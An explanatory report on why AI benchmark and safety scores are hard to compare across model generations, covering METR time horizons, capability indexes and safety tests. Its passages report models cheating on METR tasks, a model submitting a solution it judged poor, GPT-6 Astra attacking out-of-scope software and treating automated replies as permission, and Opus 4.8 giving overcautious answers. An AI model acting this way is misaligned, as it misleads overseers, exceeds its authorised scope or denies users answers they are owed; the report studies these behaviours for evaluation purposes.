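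METR considers none of the three figures robust. It believed that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The scoring rule matters less for older models because they cheated less. Among the public models METR had tested in its ReAct harness, Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating. Two generations scored under the same rule may therefore still not be comparable, if the rule affects a large share of one model's results and almost none of the other's. METR believes the wording of the harness's prompts and of the tasks can also influence how often a model cheats, so changing the prompts could change the horizon too.

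### METR's harnesses and the developers' own

METR tries each new model on a small set of development tasks to choose a suitable harness, then runs the main test, so the harness can vary across the series. Even in the original series, METR slightly modified its usual harness for o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The chart is therefore closer to comparing each model at its best than to comparing them like for like.

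The usual harnesses are Triframe and ReAct, the simple loop described earlier. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, several others propose actions, and another group rate the proposals. It then carries out the highest-rated one. Critics have suspected that developers' own products, which have had far more engineering work, would give much longer horizons.

METR (2026) tested this in February with two models. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and now ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. It then resampled the data many times and counted how often the developer's harness did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

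A shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the result for Claude Code, because the preliminary horizon barely changed when METR raised Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million. Claude Code and Codex are both mainly for people who check the work as it proceeds, and the transcripts reflected this. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though no user was present. In one case, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan and submitted it anyway.

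METR concluded that the developers' harnesses make no huge difference for these models. They could still make a moderate difference, because the confidence intervals of time horizons often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Codex might also work better with GPT-5-Codex, a version METR did not test, than with GPT-5.

Preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. If so, using either harness for both models would favour one developer. Choosing the better harness for each model avoids this but adds another setting that can change between generations.

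### Longer and more open-ended tasks

By May 2026, METR was warning on its chart that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. None of those tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so the strongest models fail too few of them for METR to estimate their limit.

METR published its next major update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

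Adding longer tasks of the same kind extends the scale upwards, and testing models already on the chart on these tasks can link them to the earlier suite. Tasks that call for judgement are harder to fit into the same series. When staff decide whether a proposed evaluation is useful, the scoring is no longer automatic, and the task may measure a different ability from coding tasks. A model that is strong at coding and weak at judgement would have a shorter horizon on a mixed suite than on coding tasks alone, even if it had not become worse at anything.

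### Version numbers, backfilling and freezing

The UK AI Security Institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains how Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that run in Inspect, marks breaks in a series. Each test has a version, such as 3-A. The number changes when an update could affect scores (for example, new scoring logic, different data, a longer time limit or another prompt), so results from 3-A and 4-A may not be comparable. The letter changes when only the commands for running the test differ, so results from 3-A and 3-B remain comparable.

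The guide gives the example of MLE-bench, a test in which agents enter machine learning competitions. The step from 3-A to 4-B raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes. These are the guide's illustrative scores:

| | Version 3 | Version 4 | Format effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% | +1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% | +1.5 |
| Model difference | +3.1 | +3.5 | |

Testing GPT-4o before the upgrade and GPT-5 after it would show a gain of 4.6 points. Testing both models on the same version would show a gain of 3.1 or 3.5 points, depending on the version. Given the standard errors in the example, two independent scores would have to differ by about 15 points to be statistically significant, so even the 4.6-point gain could easily be due to chance.

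The guide offers two remedies, backfilling and freezing the old version. METR's practice of running some models in both versions provides a third option.

| Method | What the tester runs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Backfilling | Old models in the new version | A full test of every old model, with gaps for withdrawn ones |
| Freezing | New models in the old version | Known errors and a low ceiling remain |
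| Overlap | A few models in both versions | Other models' scores need an uncertain conversion |

Backfilling agent tests takes many runs and a lot of time. METR estimates that a full evaluation of one model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, including time to restart failed runs and check for cheating. Fourteen models therefore require about 14,000 runs, though a tester can save time by running several models at once and already knows which harness suits each one.

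Freezing the evaluation lets testers compare new models with withdrawn ones, because the old scores stay valid. It also requires them to keep the old software working and use it for each new model, even after a better version exists. METR could have continued with its 170 tasks for a while, but only 14 of them took eight hours or more, too few to measure the newest models precisely. Continuing would also have meant keeping tasks with known scoring errors.

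A version number shows which results are comparable only if the tester changes it whenever the method changes. METR's correction of March 2026 changed published horizons by up to 20%, but the series is still called version 1.1. METR recalculated the chart, so it remains consistent. But a reader who copied Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in January and compares it with that of a model added in April is comparing results from two formulas, both labelled version 1.1.

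## Capability indexes: putting scores from different tests on one scale

METR could rerun models when it changed its suite because it runs the tests itself. Nobody has that control over the field's benchmarks as a whole. Many last only a year or two before the leading models score close to 100% and developers move on to harder ones. An old model may therefore have scores only on benchmarks that nobody runs on new models. A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, so readers can compare old and new models even when they share no benchmarks.

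The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical model to put scores from many sources on one scale. By contrast, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own set of tests and averages the results to produce its Intelligence Index.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

The ECI comes from work by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

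score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(C − D)])

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the formula of item response theory, with models in place of pupils. Ho and colleagues apply it to average scores on whole benchmarks, because results for single questions are often unavailable.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect of the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4.

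| Expected score of a model at | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates these three models better, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range, because a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with 13 on ARC-AGI.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so a position on it has meaning only relative to other positions. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no margin of error, and the interval for any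 other model describes its position relative to them. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

### Comparing two models through a third

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models with scores on several benchmarks make it possible to put the rest on the same scale.

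Suppose testers ran an old model only on an easy benchmark and a new model only on a hard one, and each scored 50%. A third model scored 80% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, each score gives a distance between model and benchmark:

C − D = log[score / (1 − score)] / 0.1

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50%, so C − D = 0 | – |
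| Third model | 80%, so C − D = +13.9 | 20%, so C − D = −13.9 |
| New model | – | 50%, so C − D = 0 |

The third model is 13.9 points above the old one and 13.9 points below the new one, so the new model leads the old one by 27.7 points (the rounded gaps add up to 27.8). The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 6% for the old model on the hard benchmark and about 94% for the new model on the easy one.

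This result depends heavily on the third model. If its tester had used a better harness on the hard benchmark and got 35% instead of 20%, that benchmark would look easier, and the new model's lead over the old one would shrink to 20.1 points even though neither model's score had changed. The example also assumes that the slopes are known. Four scores are just enough to place three models and two benchmarks, so estimating the slopes as well would take more models.

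The real index has many such links. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after an adjustment for guessing, because scores near 0% or 100% are poor measures of a model's ability. According to hugobowne's notes, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic built its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, because too few results link the internal data to the rest.

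### How a format effect becomes capability

The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 13 of the benchmarks are the organisation's own evaluations, 32 come from outside leaderboards and 14 from developers' reports. Ho and colleagues say that Epoch AI's own runs use consistent set-ups, but that outside sources generally don't test all models on a benchmark in the same harness. They left out the many agents built specially for SWE-bench Verified, but the index doesn't otherwise correct for the harness. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example at different effort levels or from different hosting companies, the index uses the highest.

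Adding a format effect f to the formula shows what an uncorrected one does:

log[score / (1 − score)] = α(C − D) + f

If f is the same for every model on a benchmark, the fit lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty, and the capability estimates don't change. But if f is larger for newer models on most of their benchmarks, the fit cannot separate it from capability.

Suppose all slopes are 0.1 and better harnesses lift a new model from 50% to 60% on every benchmark, while the older models' scores come from plainer harnesses. The new model's ECI rises by log(1.5)/0.1, or 4.1 points. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models gain 0.55 of their units a year, which is roughly 13 to 16 ECI points, judging by where the two anchor models stand in their paper. The better harnesses would therefore look like three or four months of progress. If they raised the score on only one of eight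 benchmarks, the error would be about half a point. The error would also be a one-time increase, so the trend would stay too steep year after year only if formats kept becoming more favourable.

Keeping the highest score has a similar but smaller effect. If a model has six equally good effort settings, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the six will be 2.5 points too high on average. An older model's score isn't inflated this way if the model has only one setting.

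Developer-reported scores may bias the index in the opposite direction. Nearly all of them are on older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so they mostly concern older models, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may have picked flattering results. Anthropic reported 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to evaluation settings. After the adjustment for guessing, these scores become 53% and 40%. With a slope of 0.1, that is a difference of 5.4 ECI points on this benchmark. The index uses Epoch AI's own runs of GPQA-Diamond, so this gap doesn't affect it, but similar gaps may affect it through tests that Epoch AI doesn't run. If those gaps inflate the scores of older models more than those of newer ones, the index understates progress. Nobody has measured which of these errors is larger.

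### How well the index predicts scores

Ho and colleagues cross-validated their formula by withholding a tenth of the scores at a time and predicting them from the rest. The mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, so a format effect of that size on one benchmark would not stand out from the formula's ordinary errors.

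They also varied their choices to see whether the results held.

| Change to the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Dropping random benchmarks, 100 times | Median gain of 0.54 units a year (95% of results from 0.43 to 0.64) |
| Adding the sparse data from before 2023 | Gain of 0.42 units a year |
| A straight line with cut-offs at 0% and 100% instead of the S-shaped curve | About equally accurate |
| Another benchmark as the fixed point | Capabilities hardly change |
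| Admitting models with fewer scores | Similar results, with more outliers |

The checks show that the estimated trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks or on the exact curve, but they are much less informative about formats. If the format gave newer models an advantage on most benchmarks, that advantage would remain after removing any random selection of them. The appendix that describes the checks also mentions one on the evaluation set-up but doesn't report its results.

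In the most relevant test, Ho and colleagues checked for gaming by comparing 9 recent benchmarks on which a leading developer had published at least one score with 10 on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large (the p-values ran from 0.10 to 0.37), so this could be chance. Developers have the most reason to tune their harnesses for benchmarks on which they publish scores, so a large format advantage would probably have shown up here. But 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest one.

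Format effects also probably don't explain the biggest change in the series. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. To produce this alone, better formats would have had to add 8 to 10 ECI points a year. On a benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's, that means raising a score of 50% to about 66% in the first year. The same would have had to happen on most other benchmarks, and again the next year. Reasoning is a more plausible cause, since every model that set a new high after October 2024 reasons before it answers. The speed-up itself is uncertain, because the same method reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated series that had none.

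A single score also hides a model's relative strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, which is high enough to justify a common scale but far from perfect. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single score with four, partly because people and models can have opposite strengths. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, and many models show the opposite pattern. In school testing terms, the index links the benchmarks' scores but does not equate them, because the benchmarks don't all measure the same construct.

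Working with single questions would avoid some of these problems, but it takes a lot of data. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, used results from more than 4,000 open models to reweight benchmark questions so that the ranking would match a simulated user preference. They then predicted the order of models with at least 70 billion parameters that they had not used in the weighting. They ordered 78% of pairs correctly on one measure of helpfulness and 62% on another, compared with 54% and 48% without reweighting. Without special selection, the method needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Twenty models could be enough, but only if the researchers already knew which twenty to use. These results are for rankings, which are easier to predict than scores, and no developer has close to 1,000 leading models.

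### FrontierMath Tier 4 before and after its correction

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a very hard mathematics test that Epoch AI runs itself. The original version had 50 problems, and Epoch AI later put its error rate at 40%. In June 2026 it published a corrected version with 43 problems.

The index treats the two versions as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope. If a model has scores on both, only the score on the newer version counts. This avoids counting the same problems twice, but it means no model links the two versions directly, so their relative difficulty has to come from other benchmarks. For models with only the old score, Epoch AI adjusts for the errors by treating 60% as the maximum, so 30% on the old version becomes 50%. This keeps older models in the index without rerunning them, but it assumes that a model could not earn a point on a faulty problem.

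A change of harness isn't necessarily treated this way. Epoch AI replaced its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026, but the list has only one entry for the benchmark and doesn't show whether scores from the old harness remain in the fit.

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives a best score of about 5% at the launch of Tier 4 in July 2025 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected version in September 2026. The two scores come from different models and different versions of the test. Epoch AI's list doesn't name the older models it ran on the corrected version, so a reader can't find the earlier model's score on that version there, but can work out limits for it.

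The best model of July 2025 solved two or three of the 50 problems, about 20 of which were faulty. Suppose all 20 were corrected and kept in the new version, and the model solved every one. It would then have at most 23 of the new version's 43 problems, or 53%, assuming none of the 43 are entirely new. Astra would still lead by 44 points. Epoch AI's own adjustment raises the model's score from 5% to 8%, which makes the lead about 89 points. That estimate is much more plausible, since a model that failed nearly all the sound problems would probably have failed most of the others too.

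The rise therefore supports the claim that AI went from solving almost none of these problems to solving almost all of them in 14 months. Correcting the errors can't explain most of the rise. These two scores don't show how much of it came from larger token budgets, tools or reasoning effort. The benchmark also can't measure much further progress, because Astra's score is about one problem short of the maximum and, with so few problems, the 95% interval runs from roughly 88% to above 99%.

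### Artificial Analysis tests every model itself

Artificial Analysis avoids mixing sources. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it runs every model under identical conditions, with the same prompts and scoring. The token limit still differs between generations by design. Models without a reasoning mode may write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, while reasoning models get the maximum their developers allow.

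The index is a weighted average of test scores and does not estimate how difficult each test is, so replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers every model's score. The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came out in January 2026. The top score had climbed back above 60 by June, when version 4.1 gave more weight to agent tasks, replaced two tests with harder successors and raised the turn limit in another from 100 to 250.

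The next table compares scores from 7 June, preserved in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), with those Artificial Analysis (2026) published nine days later when it announced version 4.1.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 |
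| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |

Gemini lost twice as many points as Opus 4.8, so its deficit grew from 4.2 points to 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro overtook MiMo-V2.5-Pro. A reader who compared Gemini's old score with Opus 4.8's new one would conclude that Gemini was slightly ahead. Subtracting the average drop of 8.6 points from the old scores would give errors of up to 3.4 points, when the top two models are only one point apart. (MEO Advisors' list doesn't give effort settings, so a different setting could account for part of a change.)

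The same thing happened in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1, 2 points ahead of Astra on that version, but comparing that score with Astra's on version 4.3 would make the lead look like 10 points. Between those versions, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA-Diamond because leading models had saturated it, replaced the customer-service test, and moved to a new edition of Terminal-Bench, which it ran in a different harness.

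How easily older models can be kept on the index after an update depends on what changes. If only the grading method changes, evaluators need only regrade the stored answers. Version 4.1.1 mainly replaced the language models that grade answers, but it also adopted a newer edition of the customer-service test. Artificial Analysis (2026) applied the update to all published scores. Most scores changed by less than a point, and the largest change was a rise of 2.7 points. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, also includes new grades for all models on a set of physics problems.

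When an index adds tests, models have to be run on them. Version 5.0, released in October, added three tests and dropped four. None of its nine tests had been in the June index in the same form. The company's version history doesn't list which older models it ran on the new tests. The company can't run models that their developers have withdrawn, so those models' scores end with an earlier version, and the weighted average provides no way to carry them over to the new one.

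Scores on one part of version 5 aren't fully comparable, even among current models. AA-Briefcase, an office-work test that makes up 15% of the index, uses an Elo rating, which is calculated from pairwise comparisons as in chess. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model and converts it with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000, so a difference of 100 Elo points changes the index by 0.75 points. Freezing keeps old scores from falling as stronger competitors arrive. But two models' ratings can then come from comparisons with different competitors and, since the company changed the panel of judges in September, from different judges.

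Changing the tests causes a different problem for each index. Epoch AI refits all its data together, so an old model keeps a place on the scale, but its score can shift slightly when Epoch adds results for other models. Artificial Analysis scores are easier to interpret within a version, but they can't be compared across versions. To handle this, Raschka stores the date of each score in his model gallery and checks the index version before updating any of them (*AA Intelligence Index*).

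## Safety tests: multiple choice, conversation and agent versions of the same question

Safety tests mostly measure how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses a harmful request, tells users what they want to hear or acts without permission, while the benchmarks in a capability index measure what it can do. Scores on safety tests are often close to 100%, so small differences matter. A model that improves from 98% to 99% harmless answers gives half as many harmful ones, and a change of format can easily produce a difference of that size.

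### The same questions without answer options

Many safety benchmarks are multiple choice, although people rarely give a chatbot lettered options. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked five models 220 questions in both forms. They came from three safety tests and two tests of knowledge:

- BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages. Sometimes the right answer is that the passage doesn't say.
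- TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy test checks whether a model agrees with an opinion just because the user holds it.
- The knowledge tests are MMLU and a few questions about AI systems.

| Safe or correct answers | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Format effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
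| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI facts | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the options raised the scores on all three safety tests and lowered them on MMLU. On a knowledge question, the options may help a model recognise an answer it could not recall. In the sycophancy test, one option is the answer that pleases the user, and a model may be less likely to give that answer when it isn't listed. Gringras suggests this explanation but did not test it.

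A program scored the multiple-choice version by reading the chosen letter, while a language model judged the open answers. The differences between formats therefore reflect the change in scoring as well as the change in answer form, so they don't show that a model became safer when the options were removed.

On sycophancy, the effect also differed greatly between models.

| Sycophancy test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Format effect |
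|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |

GPT-5.2 leads Opus 4.6 by 15 points in one format and trails it by 15 in the other. Mistral also overtakes DeepSeek when the format changes. The test has only 70 questions, so either 15-point lead could be chance. The 30-point swing is less likely to be chance, since its standard error is about 11 points even if each question counts as a single observation in each format.

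On BBQ, GPT-5.2 gave 12 wrong answers out of 120 when the questions included answer options and one when they didn't. The version without options is closer to how people use a chatbot, but every model scored at least 97.5% on it, so it barely distinguishes between the models.

### Agent versions

In his main experiment, Gringras ran six models on BBQ, TruthfulQA, the sycophancy test and a test of whether models refuse the right requests. He scored 60,112 answers and compared four ways of running each model:

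- Direct: the model answers the question in one step.
- ReAct: the model can use a calculator, a text search and a notepad before it answers.
- Critic: a second copy of the model reviews the answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into parts, separate copies work on the parts, and the model combines their results.

The average share of safe answers was 75.9% when models answered directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The first three are practically equal. Map-reduce scored 7.3 points lower than direct answering, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

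Results differ widely between models, which the average doesn't show. The next table leaves out Gemini 3 Pro because an older Gemini version had answered the sycophancy questions and Gringras had to discard the results.

| All four tests | Direct | Map-reduce | Format effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% | −6.1 |
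| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 67.9% | +0.9 |

Llama rose from last place to second, and Opus's lead over it shrank from 18.2 points to 1.8. On sycophancy alone, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8, but the average across models rose by only 0.4 points.

Much of the loss occurs because the copies that work on the parts of a question seldom see the answer options, so a multiple-choice question turns into an open one during the run. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Opus recovered 91% of the loss, GPT-5.2, Mistral and DeepSeek recovered between 40% and 66%, and Llama recovered none. In the format experiment, he also sent the whole question to three copies and combined their answers. That made almost no difference, with 772 good answers out of 1,100 either way in multiple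 choice, and 843 against 837 in the open version.

A deployed assistant rarely receives lettered options, so part of the 7.3-point loss may not occur in real use. Someone else also needs to repeat the experiment, because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. With Opus 4.6 excluded from the results, the loss is 5.6 points.

The critic had a less visible effect. When a BBQ passage did not contain the answer, models with a critic recognised this slightly more often than models without one (98.6% against 96.8%). But when the passage did contain the answer, adding the critic lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a follow-up experiment, a review step with strongly worded warnings about bias lowered BBQ accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral.

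A new model can be overcautious in the same way even without a critic. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports 72.1% accuracy on BBQ questions with a clear answer, down from 81.3% for Opus 4.7. About 97% of the errors were "cannot be determined". In Gringras's format experiment, removing the answer options raised accuracy on such questions from 91.1% to 99.3%. Testing Opus 4.8 without the options would show whether it is too cautious in ordinary answers or only when offered a cautious option.

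*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three models in four set-ups, changing only the system around them. The set-ups ranged from a plain chatbot to a prompt that told the model to help users check its answers. Two coders rated 180 transcripts without knowing which set-up had produced each one. The prompt about checking raised one model to the top of the scale for helping users check answers and left another model's score unchanged. If the transcripts were evenly divided, there were only 15 for each model in each set-up, which is enough to reveal a contrast this extreme but not to measure smaller effects.

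Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that a test of the model alone can't establish how a product will behave. They give the example of two medical services that use the same model. One sends a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other first makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies. The second service behaves more safely, but any test of the model alone would give both the same score.

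### One model through two interfaces

Developers can show this difference by testing a model both with and without a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported results through its programming interface (API) without a system prompt and on its chat product, claude.ai, with one. The model avoided harm in 97.98% of single harmful requests on the API and 99.17% on claude.ai, so its failure rate was 2.4 times as high on the API.

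| Failures on harmful requests | API | claude.ai | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.02% | 0.83% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.57% | 2.22% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.82% | 1.32% | 27% |

Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, failures fell by 21% on the API and 63% on claude.ai. Anthropic strengthened the system prompt before the launch, so if Opus 4.7 ran with an earlier version, the prompt may account for part of the larger drop on claude.ai. Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest failures on the API and Opus 4.8 had the fewest on claude.ai, so the safest model also depends on the interface. If the margins of error in the card are 95% intervals, both leads are larger than chance would explain.

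The system prompt on claude.ai makes the models refuse more harmless requests. Opus 4.8 refused 0.49% of them there, compared with 0.36% on the API, and Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.91%, compared with 0.40%.

The product's prompt does not always help, either. In long conversations that test child safety, moving from the API to claude.ai raised Opus 4.7's share of appropriate conversations from 83% to 97% but lowered Sonnet 4.6's from 95% to 84%. Both changes exceed the margins of error. Anthropic found a similar pattern in a later pair of models when it tested how often they acknowledged other points of view on political topics.

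| Acknowledged other views | API | claude.ai | Format effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 ("old") | 45.7% | 52.9% | +7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 ("new") | 41.4% | 60.2% | +18.8 |
| Model difference | −4.3 | +7.3 | |

The newer model is worse on the API and better on claude.ai, where the system prompt tells the model to be even-handed. The first column is relevant to developers who build on the API, and the second to people who use the chat product.

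Conversations are much harder to pass than single requests. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.8 gave a harmless answer to 99.05% of risky single requests on the API but behaved appropriately throughout only 58% of conversations (with a margin of 14 points). On claude.ai, it behaved appropriately throughout 78% of conversations. Some decline is inevitable, because one bad reply makes the whole conversation a failure. But if the model failed independently in 0.95% of its replies, a conversation would need about 57 replies for the pass rate to fall to 58%. The rest of the gap must come from harder content and different grading. In these tests, a simulated user follows a script of tactics written by Anthropic's experts, and a separate rubric defines what counts as appropriate.

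### When developers replace their safety tests

Companies revise their safety tests from one model to the next, partly to keep up with new threats and partly because models stop failing the old tests. Recent model cards generally include results for at least one older model on the new tests.

| Card for | What changed | Older model in the new results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | More policy areas, some new prompts, English only | Opus 4 |
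| Claude Opus 4.8 | New graders and a new simulated user | Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview, Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | A new test with conversations about elections | Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | A new set of alignment tests | GPT-5.6 Sol |

In the card for Opus 4.1, Anthropic described its changes as small, but the changes for Opus 4.8 were larger. Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader of single answers because Sonnet 4 tended to give very high or very low scores and sometimes passed moderate violations. Opus 4.6 also replaced Opus 4.1 as the simulated user in conversations, and it was more persuasive when trying to steer the model towards harm. Because the simulated user had changed, every older model needed new conversations as well as new grades.

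Mythos Preview scored lower after such an update. According to *Section 8*, a summary of part of that model's card, it originally avoided harm in 97.84% of harmful requests. The later card for Opus 4.8 gives its score as 97.23%, a 28% rise in its failure rate, apparently because the test was revised. The drop of 0.61 points is slightly larger than the 0.55-point improvement from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 on the API. Using an older model's score from its original card could therefore hide an improvement of this size or show one that did not happen.

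Recent models scored close to the maximum on a set of harder single-request tests introduced with Opus 4.6, so Anthropic dropped those tests too. Anthropic ran its new election test on both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses.

OpenAI tests Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, by repeating attacks from earlier testing periods and running new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The repeated attacks provide a fixed standard, but developers have had time to train newer models against them. Using the new attackers keeps the test difficult, though comparing generations with them would require running them against the older models too.

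### Two opposite results on staying within scope

In September 2026, two sets of tests gave opposite results on whether GPT-6 Astra keeps to its assigned scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the violation rate was 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

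The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the reverse. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in a simulated security exercise, Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise's scope in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The percentages for Astra and Sol would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If so, the 23-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points and is unlikely to be due to chance.

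OpenAI's simulation used everyday coding work, which seldom gives a model a reason to attack anything, while AISI gave the models a security exercise and drew on earlier incidents to look for a known kind of failure. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra first received a summary of previous failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to look for a way around the rules.

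They also counted different things. A completed attack requires both the willingness to start and the skill to finish:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Astra could have had the higher rate even if it tried no more often than Sol, by succeeding in nearly five times as large a share of its attempts. But AISI found that Astra also carried out other forbidden activities more often, so greater skill is probably not the whole explanation.

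AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the programs that detect and block attacks, and it says OpenAI's standard safeguards should stop this behaviour. The 29.2% is therefore evidence about what the model does when those safeguards are missing or fail, not an estimate of how often the public version would do the same.

The harness's automated replies may have affected only Astra. Astra often asked for permission before an attack and was told to use its own judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. If a person had answered "no", Astra might have stopped, which might have lowered its rate but not the older models' rates.

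The wording of the rules can also matter. OpenAI describes a test from July 2026 in which Sol took two unauthorised actions. AISI had listed the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not, but had not explained how the model could use the open internet. It considers this a possible contributing cause. In the September test, AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local parts were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear rules can't account for all of the behaviour.

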